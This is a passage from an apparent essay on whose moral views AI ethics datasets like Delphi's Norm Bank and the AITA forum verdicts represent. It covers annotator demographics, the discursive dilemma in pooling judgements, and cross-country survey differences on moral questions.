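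The evidence is less settled than Jiang and colleagues suggest. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery replied to Knobe in 2023 that this picture of the field was badly misleading, because many studies find demographic differences. In 2017 Philippe Rochat and two colleagues tested the chairman effect in eight cultures and found that it reversed in rural Samoa and Vanuatu, where people were more likely to call the good effect intentional. Jiang and colleagues cite Stich and Machery's reply, whose title refers to demographic differences, as a concern about the competency of judges, so a reader would not learn that the stability claim itself is in dispute.

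Even if Knobe is right, people can show the same stable effects and still reach different verdicts. Suppose researchers in two countries ask about an insult. In the first, 85% of people condemn it when it is deliberate and 60% when it is accidental. In the second, the figures are 45% and 20%. The effect of intention is 25 points in both countries, but a dataset that stores the majority's verdict would label both insults wrong in the first country and neither wrong in the second. Many of the intuitions in this literature also concern knowledge, free will or intention, rather than everyday questions such as whether it is rude to leave a wedding early.

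### What AITA has in common with the American public

*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on AITA. It covers 369,161 posts and about 11 million comments from April 2018 to July 2021. After reading several hundred posts, three of the researchers listed 29 types of dilemma, such as breaking a promise, revealing a secret or failing to do what a relative expects. About 1,200 online workers then sorted 5,090 posts by type, and a language model trained on their answers sorted the rest.

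The most common issue, found in 44% of posts, was doing something that a person close to the poster disapproves of. Cheating drew the most condemnation. The forum's verdicts also followed patterns found in psychology experiments. For example, users condemned intentional harm more often than accidental harm, but only slightly (39% versus 35%).

The researchers also compared counting each comment once with weighting it by its upvotes, which readers can give without writing anything. The results correlated at 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. This partly answers the worry that a few frequent commenters speak for the forum, since a wider group of readers seems to favour similar verdicts. However, upvoters are Reddit users too and can vote only on the comments they see.

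To look beyond Reddit, the team asked Americans on an online work platform to describe a time when they had worried about being in the wrong. They recruited 550 people to match the census on some traits, then dropped 40 whose answers were too short or came from ChatGPT. The remaining 510 described much the same problems as AITA's posters. The frequencies of the 29 types of problem in the two samples correlated at 0.73, well above the 0.4 that the researchers had predicted. However, accidental harm was the most common type in the new sample but not on AITA.

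This survey does not confirm that the findings apply to the general population, although Nautilus, a science magazine, reported that it did. Its participants were 39 on average, while the average American adult is in their late forties, and all the participants did paid tasks online, as most dataset annotators do. The correlation of 0.73 also concerns topics, and two families can argue about the same topic, such as whether a son should phone his mother every week, and reach opposite conclusions.

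Yudkin and colleagues made two comparisons of verdicts, and both give the shared-sense view some support. In one, 144 further participants judged the 510 new stories. The types of behaviour they considered most wrong tended to be those that AITA users condemned most, with a correlation of 0.68. But the AITA users had judged different stories, so this shows agreement only about types of behaviour. It is little evidence of agreement about particular cases, because every type includes some stories that are condemned and others that are not. Even for cheating, the average share of negative votes on AITA was 45%.

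The other comparison is more useful because both groups judged the same stories. The online workers who sorted the 5,090 posts also gave verdicts on them, and these correlated with Reddit's at 0.59. The researchers had included equal numbers of posts that Reddit had cleared, condemned and split over. Only three or four workers judged each post, so some of the mismatch is probably chance, and a larger panel might have agreed with Reddit more closely. However, a correlation can miss a difference in severity, since it would have been the same if the workers had condemned every poster ten percentage points more often than Reddit did.

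Americans who do online piecework tend to make the same judgements as the forum, with plenty of disagreement over individual stories, so the forum's judgements are not peculiar to Reddit. This evidence doesn't show whether people in other countries would agree, and Yudkin and colleagues limit their conclusions to everyday dilemmas in English and in the United States. They suggest that collectivist societies, which stress group harmony and duties to family, might have even more dilemmas about relationships.

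If so, those societies could share AITA's most common topics and still reject its verdicts. Of the 29 types, AITA's users were most lenient about failing to do what someone close expects, where an average of 24% of votes went against the person. People who care more about duties to parents may well judge the same conduct more harshly.

### From "people" to "US participants"

The Delphi team's description of whose judgements it had collected became narrower over time. In the abstract of *Delphi*, their first paper on the system, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described the Norm Bank as examples of "people's ethical judgments". They stated only in the body of the paper that the judgements mainly concerned English-speaking cultures of the United States in this century. By 2025 the team's abstract itself described Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of "US participants".

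The team became more hopeful about moral agreement between its first paper and its 2025 article. The first paper does not cite Rawls, and it rejects basing moral judgements on universal precepts because people of different ages, cultures and politics judge differently. To deal with this, the researchers combined datasets whose makers had gathered judgements "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". But accepting workers regardless of background does not guarantee a varied group, and the Norm Bank's annotators were not varied. The 2025 article cites research from law, anthropology and psychology on similarities between moral systems, and suggests that it may be possible to teach AI "moral universals".

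The 2025 article still has traces of the wider claim. It describes the agree-or-disagree labels in Delphi's training data as what "general society" thinks, without specifying which society. The omission matters because, in an example from the same article, Delphi calls it normal to eat with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean.

### The cases on which most people agree

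This view holds up only for a core of easy cases. Delphi's training results suggest how large that core is within the Norm Bank. After training on 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,400 judgements, the model matched 86.9% of the annotators' labels. Training on the full set raised this to 93.2%. Most of the labels therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn very quickly, such as that helping is good and stealing is bad. The underlying model had already been trained on a great deal of web text and may have learned much of this there. The annotators were also American workers, so the pattern might not be shared elsewhere.

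The Indian annotators' close match with the ETHICS labels is slight evidence that the shared core of moral judgments extends to other groups, at least for cases already filtered for clarity. Almost any group could supply the labels for such cases.

People post on AITA because they are unsure whether they were wrong, or because a friend has told them they were. Yudkin and colleagues note that flagrant wrongdoing is probably missing from their data for that reason. People are more likely to ask whether they may skip a sister's wedding than whether they may steal a neighbour's car, and a shared rule against theft does not settle the question about the wedding.

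## The view that the data speak for those who built and labelled them

For most of these datasets, paid workers following a research team's instructions labelled cases like the skipped wedding. On this view, the morality in the data is that of a small hired group, and the web supplied only the situations. The researchers decided who could join the group, what to ask and which answers to keep.

### Who the workers were

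Only 137 paid workers wrote the 292,000 rules of thumb in Social Chemistry, an average of more than 2,100 each. They also labelled the rules. Forbes and colleagues report that 89% of these workers were white and 7% Black, 55% were women, and 94% had spent ten years or more in the United States. More than half were single and 63% had no children, although many of the rules concern how spouses and parents should behave.

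The workers were mostly white and American, like AITA's users, but they were older. About 19% were in their forties, whereas only 3.4% of Vice survey respondents were 45 or over. The two groups are therefore not interchangeable, and a dataset can include a 22-year-old's problem judged by a 45-year-old.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) lists what the builders of Delphi's source datasets reported about their workers.

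| Dataset | White | Age | At least some college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 89% | 66% under 40 | 80% |
| Moral Stories | 77% | 56% under 40 | 89% |
| Social Bias Frames | 82% | 36 on average | no figure |
| ETHICS | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Scruples (paid workers) | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The ETHICS and Scruples teams both hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2016 study which found that American workers there were younger, whiter, better educated and more often Democrats than the public, and had lower incomes. This is the best available guess about who worked on the two datasets, though ETHICS also used workers in Canada and Britain. Datasets often lack detailed descriptions of their annotators. Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, cite a review of 63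 datasets of offensive language, only 12 of which included one.

Scruples is largely an exception to this view. Paid workers supplied only the comparisons in Dilemmas, at five or ten per pair of actions, so roughly nine-tenths of the judgements in Scruples came from the forum. The long cases in ETHICS also use forum verdicts, but they make up about 8% of that dataset. Delphi used none of these forum verdicts. According to Fraser and colleagues, it used only Dilemmas from Scruples, for a feature that compared two actions, and its makers removed that feature soon after release.

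### Instructions and filters as moral choices

Workers were told to write rules as if for a five-year-old, which affects what the rules contain, because adults explaining manners to a small child tend to give short, confident rules and leave out the exceptions. Workers could skip a situation they found unclear, but every rule had to include a judgement, so they could not answer "it depends".

Forbes and colleagues illustrate their guidelines with sample rules, some of which take a moral position. For a post about not tipping a cashier, they give the good rule as "people usually needn't tip cashiers in shops", which is advice for a country where tipping is common. In another example, someone is angry at a sister who missed their father's funeral because of his criminal past. The researchers approve the rule that families may cut off contact with a relative who commits serious crimes. They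 chose it to show that a rule should make sense without its story, but many people who put duty to parents first would reject it.

Before joining the project, workers took a paid quiz on the guidelines and submitted sample rules for review. Those who passed moved to a trial stage, in which the researchers read every rule the workers wrote. These checks assessed the form of the rules, so they may have had little effect on moral content. This is hard to confirm because the demographic figures cover only the workers who passed the checks.

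The instructions for ETHICS had a more direct effect on the verdicts. For the short commonsense cases, Hendrycks and colleagues told workers to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Workers therefore invented each story to fit a label that was already set. The researchers avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. In the part on well-being, workers ranked experiences by how pleasant they would be for "a typical person from the US", so a worker from another country who followed this instruction would have had to guess how Americans felt.

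The ETHICS team discarded scenarios on which workers disagreed. This is sensible if the disagreement came from careless work or bad writing. But if the workers understood a scenario and still disagreed about it, discarding it is a moral choice, because the dataset then leaves out a real dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models trained on the cleaned data were less certain about the roughly 1,000 contested AITA stories than about clear ones. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the best model scored 69% and the other two scored 58% and 56%.

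Fraser and colleagues suspect that majority labels removed minority views from Delphi. That can't be the whole explanation, because most rules in Social Chemistry have only one set of labels (workers produced 365,000 sets for 292,000 rules), so there was rarely anything to vote on. Delphi's training data included opposing rules, but the model gives only one verdict per question, so much of the averaging of views probably happened during training.

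### Delphi's answers and its annotators' likely views

If the labellers supplied Delphi's morality, its answers should resemble theirs. Fraser and colleagues tested this by adapting three psychological questionnaires into statements for Delphi to accept or reject. They wrote several versions of each item because Delphi's answers changed with the wording. The answers gave more weight to personal autonomy than to religion or community, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. Delphi agreed with every item expressing the principle that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none that allowed harming one person for the greater good.

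Much of this pattern is typical of young, educated, liberal Westerners. That fits what the researchers knew or assumed about the annotators, but it fits AITA's users equally well, so the questionnaires can't show which group the pattern came from.

Delphi's verdicts on short stories match the annotators' supposed outlook less well. It rated all five of a set of "harmless but disgusting" acts wrong, such as a family eating its dog after a car killed it. In earlier research, people who reasoned mainly about autonomy and harm seldom condemned these acts. Delphi also rated 11 of 16 merely odd acts wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. The instruction to find a judgement in every situation, however trivial, is a more likely source of that verdict than the annotators' supposed liberalism.

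The developers could also change verdicts after training. News articles reported that an early version of the public demo answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder". By version 1.0.4, after updates meant to curb racist and sexist answers, it answered "It's acceptable". American opinion had not reversed in those few months. In a 2021 Pew poll, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal in all or most.

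### Do different annotators give different labels?

Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules and looked for demographic patterns. Women, city dwellers and people in Democratic-leaning states tended to think that slightly more people would agree with a judgement. This test had little chance of finding moral differences, since workers copied the judgement in the rule instead of giving their own.

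Studies with more varied annotators find larger differences, though mostly about whether a remark is offensive. Judging a remark offensive is close to making a moral judgement but not the same, since people can find a joke offensive without thinking it was wrong to tell it.

Pei and Jurgens had 262 people rate 1,500 Reddit comments that already had offensiveness scores. The participants were matched to the American population by sex, age and race. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the same comment about 0.29 points more offensive than white participants did. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings about 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

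The original scores correlated at 0.66 with the white participants' average ratings, but only at about 0.4 with those of Black and of Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens infer that white annotators probably produced the original scores. However, part of the gap may be due to the small number of ratings from the other groups. Each comment received about nine ratings, and in a sample that mirrors the United States, about six would come from white participants and only about one from a Black participant. A single rating is a much noisier measure of a group's opinion than an average of six, and noise lowers a correlation.

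*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English-language social media comments, from a pool of 4,554, on a five-point scale. The researchers chose half of the pool for being likely to divide opinion and much of the rest for mentioning religion, gender or sexual orientation. Participants also answered a moral foundations questionnaire.

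For some comments, the label depended on the region. In one, the commenter asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Majorities in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups called the comment offensive, while majorities in the other four groups, including Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa, did not. A company that hired annotators only in Mexico might end up with the opposite label from one that hired only in Germany. But a regional majority could be as few as three people, and the researchers picked this comment as one of the most divisive in the pool, so some of the sharpest splits are probably due to chance.

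The overall regional differences are better supported. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, a companion paper by Davani, Díaz and colleagues on the same participants, found significant differences between 25 of the 28 possible pairs of regions. Average ratings were lowest, at 0.80, in Oceania and in the group comprising China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, and highest, at 1.19, in the Arab countries. The differences remained after the researchers took account of age, gender and social status. They narrowed somewhat, but did not disappear, when participants received a definition of offensive language. All the participants said they read and wrote English well, so they were probably more alike than the populations of their countries are.

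Moral values explain a small part of these differences. Regions vary in how much people value care and purity, and people who value them more tend to find more comments offensive. To separate personal values from national ones, Davani and colleagues split each person's care score into the country's average and the person's distance from it. A person one point above the national average gave ratings 0.14 points higher. The effect of the national average was not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that individual values matter more than national norms.

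The figures support that conclusion only weakly. The estimate for the national care score was 0.27, nearly twice the individual one, but it was imprecise because it rested on 21 countries. For purity, both estimates were 0.05. Data from more countries might show that national norms matter at least as much as personal values.

### Training models on one group's ratings

Differences between people's labels matter less if training blurs them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether the differences survive training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The 1,761 answers came from a model without safety filters, and about three people rated each one. Men judged the answers 18% less toxic than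 women did. Conservatives found them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

The researchers then trained seven language models on ratings from one group at a time, with equal amounts of data from the groups they compared. They used direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method that makes a model more likely to produce answers like those people preferred. In separate runs, they kept the raters the same and changed the rating scale or how they handled disagreement. GPT-4o-mini, another AI model, scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. In the table, a difference of 0.01 is one percentage point.

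| Change in the training data | Effect on the models' answers |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Five-point ratings instead of two-point ones | toxicity 0.044 lower |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | toxicity 0.084 lower |
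| All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | toxicity 0.203 lower |

The choice of raters changed the models by five points at most. On toxicity, replacing a majority vote with the full set of ratings had more than twice the effect of replacing male raters with female raters. In this experiment, the dataset designers' choices had more influence than the raters' demographics.

Some of that influence may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set would have had only around 260 left, too few for a model to learn much from. The amount of data doesn't explain the majority vote's weaker result, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer. Compared with an untrained version, averaging cut toxicity by 0.229 and the majority vote cut it by 0.158. When one of three raters is appalled, a majority vote discards that rating,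 while an average still reflects it.

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer. Their experiment supports this for toxicity as measured by GPT-4o-mini. But a less toxic model does not necessarily represent more people. A model trained on data from a group that tolerates blunt language could represent that group well and still score badly on toxicity.

### How much of the disagreement is demographic?

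Critics can object that demographic groups are a poor guide to anyone's judgement. In the 21-country study, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Davani and colleagues found agreement of just 0.09 to 0.14 within regions, hardly more than the 0.09 to 0.11 between each region and everyone else. Ali and colleagues found higher agreement within the groups they compared, but it was still only 0.33 to 0.44.

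*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) cites two further results that support the objection. In an analysis of eight datasets, age, gender, income, politics and similar traits explained only a limited part of the differences between annotators. Another team found that giving its models the annotators' demographic details did not significantly improve the models' predictions.

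Henderson and colleagues also tried to predict how individual AITA users would vote from what they had written elsewhere on the forum. Given each user's five most relevant comments, their model was right 71.4% of the time. About 70% of the verdicts in their data clear the poster, so a model that always did so would be nearly as accurate, though it would miss every condemnation. Even quite personal information is therefore of little help in predicting a person's next verdict.

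If so, replacing American annotators with Ghanaian ones might change a label only slightly more than replacing them with other Americans would. That is a good reason not to assume that any one worker's labels represent a group's views. It is a weaker defence of a whole dataset, because adding annotators averages out individual differences but not shared ones.

Based on the figures from the 21-country study, when *n* people from one country rate a comment, the individual part of the variation in their average rating falls to 39.5 ÷ *n*. The part due to country and region stays at 2.9 + 0.7 = 3.6, however many people from that country take part.

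- With 3 raters, the individual part is 13.2, well above 3.6.
- With 11 raters, the two parts are equal.
- With 137 raters, the individual part is about 0.3, a twelfth of the shared part.

A single rule in Social Chemistry depends heavily on who wrote it. The views in the dataset as a whole depend more on what its 137 workers had in common, such as living in the United States.

The shared part is still modest. A share of 3.6% means that a typical country's average differs from the overall average by about a fifth of the standard deviation of all ratings (√0.036 ≈ 0.19). That is enough to change the label on close cases but seldom on clear ones. But these shares measure only how severe each country's raters are overall. Raters in two countries could be equally severe on average and still disagree about many comments, if one group objected mainly to blasphemy and the other to insults against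 old people.

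## The view that the data speak for nobody in particular

Pooling judgements produces an answer to each question separately, but a person's answers to different questions depend on one another. A dataset can therefore consist entirely of sincere judgements and still represent a moral outlook that no contributor or community holds.

### Three judges and one promise

Suppose a friend asked Dan to help her move house. He told her, "I'll be there, all being well," and then stayed at home with a headache. Three judges agree that Dan acted wrongly if and only if he had made a promise and had no good excuse for breaking it, but they disagree about how this principle applies.

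| | Did Dan make a promise? | Was the headache too weak an excuse? | Did he act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but no judge believes all three of the panel's findings, each reached by two votes to one: that Dan made a promise, that he had no good excuse for breaking it, and that he did nothing wrong.

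Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives the usual version, in which a court votes on whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is liable. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in 1986. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it allows judges any consistent set of opinions, gives the judges equal weight and settles every question by the same method, looking only at the votes on that question.

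Whoever chooses the panel's voting method decides the verdict on Dan. The panel will condemn him if it votes only on the premises and deduces the conclusion from them, but clear him if it votes only on the conclusion.

Adding judges doesn't remove the contradiction. If 60% of a large crowd think Dan made a promise, 60% think his excuse was poor, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% (0.6 × 0.6) think he acted wrongly. The contradiction disappears once support for each premise passes about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is just over half. So it arises only in disputed cases, but people bring plenty of those to AITA.

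### Rules from different communities

Mixing rules can have a similar effect without any voting. Suppose that in the village of Eastfield, a daughter takes in her ageing parents and they leave her the house, while in the village of Westfield, old people move to a care home and leave equal shares to all their children. A researcher who samples rules from both might collect "you should take in your ageing parents" from Eastfield and "parents should leave their children equal shares" from Westfield. A daughter who followed the advice of a model trained on both rules would look after her mother for ten years and then accept the same inheritance as a brother who never visited. People in both villages would call that unfair. A check for logical consistency wouldn't catch the problem, because the two rules don't contradict each other.

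The Norm Bank probably mixes fewer conflicting moral views than its size suggests, since its annotators were mostly white Americans. But Americans also disagree about family duties, and Delphi's training treated each rule as a separate example, regardless of who wrote it.

Some of Delphi's answers look like views that nobody holds. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi rated practising the drums as okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and torturing a cat as cruel "in secret" but okay "if others don't see it". In an essay for the Carnegie Council, Colin Allen and Brett Karlan describe Delphi's answers as an amalgam of opinions about similarly worded situations. They note that an early version condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children.

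These examples are weak evidence against pooling, because a model trained on one person's judgements could make the same mistakes. They do show that a model can give a verdict that nobody holds, even when the annotators would all agree with each other, as they surely would about the cat.

### The "median human"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared the abilities of language models with those of a "median human". Benkler and colleagues cite the phrase as an example of treating the values of WEIRD societies as universal, though Altman was not talking about morals. The claim that pooled data represent the median person's morals has a separate problem.

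A median is defined on a single scale, so a group can have a person of median height but may have nobody in the middle on every measure. In the early 1950s Gilbert Daniels, a researcher for the US Air Force, compared 4,063 airmen on ten body measurements. Daniels counted anyone in roughly the middle third of a measurement as average on it, and no man was average on all ten. The same problem arises with moral opinions. The median answer to a yes-or-no question is the majority's answer, so the median human of Dan's panel would hold the three beliefs that no judge holds together.

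A middle position also hides how far people differ. Benkler and colleagues had an OpenAI model answer as people of various ages, sexes and nationalities, and placed the answers on a scale from traditional to secular. The answers were noticeably closer together than those of real survey respondents.

### Talat and colleagues' critique of Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that systems like Delphi should not issue moral verdicts, however accurate they become. One reason is that Delphi judges phrases that lack context, such as "stealing money if you are bored", which doesn't specify who is stealing, from whom or where. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

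Without a speaker, it is also hard to tell different kinds of judgement apart. Delphi returned "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee if you're Mormon and for drinking it if you're pregnant. A bishop might warn a Mormon off coffee for religious reasons, while a midwife might warn a pregnant woman off it for health reasons.

Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average moral judgement as the right answer. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average came very close, but anyone could check it by weighing the ox, and moral questions have no such check. Conflicting judgements are useful in a survey, which is supposed to record disagreement, but a system that tells people what is wrong cannot follow all of them.

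Talat and colleagues' last complaint is that the result is a moral common sense "which no one individual holds or is accountable for". An annotator can defend a rule or withdraw it, but after training has no control over the new verdicts that the rule helps to produce. The developers can then present those verdicts as the public's views.

### The Delphi team's replies

Jiang and colleagues answered in a later version of their paper by comparing Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has asked national samples about their values since 1981. The survey's organisers report majority opinions without endorsing them, and Jiang and colleagues say people can read Delphi's output the same way. They also warn against using Delphi for advice. The comparison is weak on the question of whose values are represented, because the survey gives the country behind each result and Delphi does not.

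Delphi's developers answer the charge of contradiction by arguing that ethics has always started from conflicting intuitions, much as science starts from conflicting measurements, and works towards consistent principles. They concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts the way philosophers require. Their reply justifies collecting contradictory judgements, but not issuing verdicts before anyone has resolved the contradictions.

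Jiang and colleagues compare pooling moral judgements to averaging many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. The average comes close to the true number, so pooled judgements might approach moral truth, if it exists. They take no position on whether it does, and the analogy fails for any prejudice that the annotators share.

Jiang and colleagues offer a more practical response, a version of Delphi combined with Gert's moral rules. It collects judgements on each situation, its parts and paraphrases of it, then uses maximum satisfiability to find the set of answers that breaks the fewest logical constraints. They report that making the answers more consistent in this way raised accuracy on deliberately tricky questions by 3.7% but lowered agreement with the annotators' labels in the Norm Bank by 2.0%.

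*Are You the A-hole?* (2026) applies the same technique to AITA. A language model turns commenters' explanations into logical statements, weighted by confidence, and a solver finds the most consistent combination. The system's verdicts differed from the popular ones 62% of the time, and independent evaluators agreed with the system 86% of the time. If both figures describe the same mix of stories, the evaluators must have rejected the popular verdict in at least 48% of cases (62 − 14). That is hard to reconcile with the moderate agreement that Yudkin and colleagues found between AITA and outside readers. Some of the gap may come from the choice of stories, or from how the language model rephrased the comments.

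Dan's case shows what such a solver does to a split panel. Give each answer a weight equal to its votes:

- Condemning Dan satisfies 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 votes.
- Clearing him because of the headache satisfies 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.
- Clearing him because he made no promise satisfies 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

The three best solutions are tied, and they are the three judges' own opinions. If confidence breaks the tie, the verdict belongs to the judge who sounded surest.

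### House style on AITA

The way the forum works is another reason to doubt that its verdicts express anyone's morals. A post gives one side of a quarrel and is written for strangers who often come to be entertained. Some posts are probably invented, but nobody can say how many because the posters are anonymous. Commenters have to assign blame using a few fixed labels, and they may learn which answers the forum rewards. If they get used to asking whether people were within their rights rather than whether they were kind, for instance, their verdicts would reflect the forum's habits more than their own moral views.

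Invented stories damage the data less than one might expect, because they still show how readers judge. Psychologists make up their test stories too. The greater risk is that people invent stories with obvious villains, which would make the forum look more united than it is.

The official verdict also depends on how the forum counts votes. According to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022), the label on the top-scoring comment becomes the verdict. But according to *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025), the forum adds up the upvotes for each label. Suppose the top comment is labelled YTA and has 500 upvotes, while three NTA comments have 300, 250 and 200. The verdict is YTA under the top-comment rule, but NTA by 750 to 500 if the upvotes are added up.

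Upvotes may also be subject to path dependency, in which early votes influence later ones, as *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) warns.

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested the effect of seeing other people's opinions. They gave 2,159 online participants two AITA dilemmas each and asked for a verdict and their confidence in it. Before answering again, some participants saw what percentage of the forum's users agreed with them, but no arguments, while a control group saw nothing about other people's views. In the control group, 5.3% of judgements weakened, meaning that the participant switched sides or became less sure. The figure was 15.9% among participants who saw the percentage, and 27.3% when it showed that they were in the minority.

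Even so, nearly three-quarters of the minority judgements did not weaken. Goglia and colleagues found little sign of conformity on the forum itself. They measured disagreement among comments posted before and after the official verdict in 4,695 long threads, on a scale from 0 (everyone chooses the same label) to 1 (the labels are evenly spread). Disagreement stayed about level after the verdict, though a smaller share of comments gave a judgement. But readers can see the leading comments long before the official verdict, so anyone inclined to follow the crowd may already have done so.

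Chen and colleagues measured the forum's opinion by counting comments, partly because upvotes tend to concentrate on the majority's side. Yudkin and colleagues found that the two ways of counting matched closely, but upvotes could still exaggerate every majority without changing which stories look worst. If they do, a story on which people privately split four to one might reach the 95% agreement that ETHICS required for its long cases.

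The forum's habits can't fully explain its verdicts, because outside readers who had no reason to follow those habits still tended to reach similar verdicts. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole* (2026) links verdicts to intergroup bias, the tendency to favour one's own group, which suggests that commenters' own loyalties influence their judgments.

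The forum's style could enter Social Chemistry, and so most of the Norm Bank, only through the post titles. One title that Forbes and colleagues list, "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend", sounds callous, and a poster who wants readers has reason to make it sound that way. The annotators never saw the full story, which might explain that the poster nurses transplant patients.

### A composite can still be closer to some people

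The main difficulty for this view is that an outlook nobody holds can still resemble some people's much more than others'. The majority's answers about Dan match each judge's on two of the three questions. Suppose a fourth person, whom nobody consulted, thinks that Dan made no promise, that a headache is a good excuse and that he did nothing wrong. The majority's answers match this person's on only one question.

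Pooling the judgements of mostly American annotators can have the same effect on a larger scale. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi agrees less with people in some non-English-speaking countries. Talat and colleagues write that such a model can at best mimic the population that supplied its data, as it was at the time. The model's common sense could therefore be recognisably American even if, as they claim, nobody holds it.

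A set of values can also be incoherent and still represent people. A country's tax code is full of compromises that no citizen would have designed, but it can represent citizens because it was made with their authority. These datasets lack that authority. Nobody authorised them, but they still match some people's judgements. A developer who confused authorisation with agreement could dismiss a complaint from Lagos that a model's morals sound American.

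## How far moral judgement differs between populations

A Nigerian's complaint that a model's morals sound American is justified only if Nigerians and Americans judge differently, which they do on some questions. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 96% of Nigerians consider homosexuality morally wrong, compared with 39% of Americans and 5% of Germans. National surveys find almost no difference on other questions, such as theft, so a skewed sample of judges would do little harm there.

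### How the World Values Survey samples and asks

The World Values Survey (WVS) is the largest source of data on these differences. National teams give the same questionnaire to a representative sample of adults in each country, mostly in face-to-face interviews at home. According to WVS Indonesia, a sample must cover at least 95% of the population, but teams may leave out small regions. The South Korean team, for example, left Jeju Island out of its planned sample of 1,200 adults.

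For the moral questions, people see a card with a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). They say whether each action "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between" (Our World in Data, *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified*, 2025). The seventh wave lists 19 items, including homosexuality, abortion, divorce, taking bribes, stealing property and a man beating his wife.

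Nearly all the wave 7 interviews took place between 2017 and 2022. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which merges that wave with the European Values Study, covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. An eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*, and the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis has already published results for Greece. But the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* (2025) schedules more fieldwork for 2027, so wave 7 is still the latest that allows comparison across many countries.

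King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) reports wave 7 results for 24 countries and counts answers from 8 to 10 as "justifiable". The table gives the percentages for ten of those countries.

| | Homosexuality | Abortion | Divorce | Casual sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Indonesia | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| South Korea | 3 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| China | 7 | 5 | 14 | 1 |
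| Poland | 22 | 15 | 28 | 12 |
| Brazil | 26 | 7 | 41 | 22 |
| Japan | 44 | 17 | 42 | 4 |
| United States | 44 | 24 | 38 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 65 | 47 | 63 | 41 |
| Sweden | 81 | 74 | 79 | 39 |

How conservative a country is relative to others depends on the issue. Japan is about as accepting of homosexuality as the United States but slightly less accepting of casual sex than Nigeria. On abortion, Americans are closer to Nigerians than to Swedes. Western countries also differ from one another. In Pew's figures, 90% of Americans call extramarital affairs morally wrong, about the same as in Indonesia and Turkey (92% each), compared with 55% of Germans. *Is gambling immoral?* (Evans, 2026) reports that 71% of Italians consider gambling immoral, while Religion News Service gives the American figure as 29%.

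The percentages also depend on the question. Only 5% of Nigerians in the table rate divorce 8 or higher, but when Pew asked directly, only 55% called it morally unacceptable, according to the Catholic World Report's *Pew report examines how people rate fellow citizens’ morals*. The surveys are several years apart, but much of the gap between that 55% and the 95% who rate divorce below 8 probably comes from people who would put it somewhere in the middle of a ten-point scale. A dataset that stores only "wrong" or "not wrong" has to count these people as one or the other.

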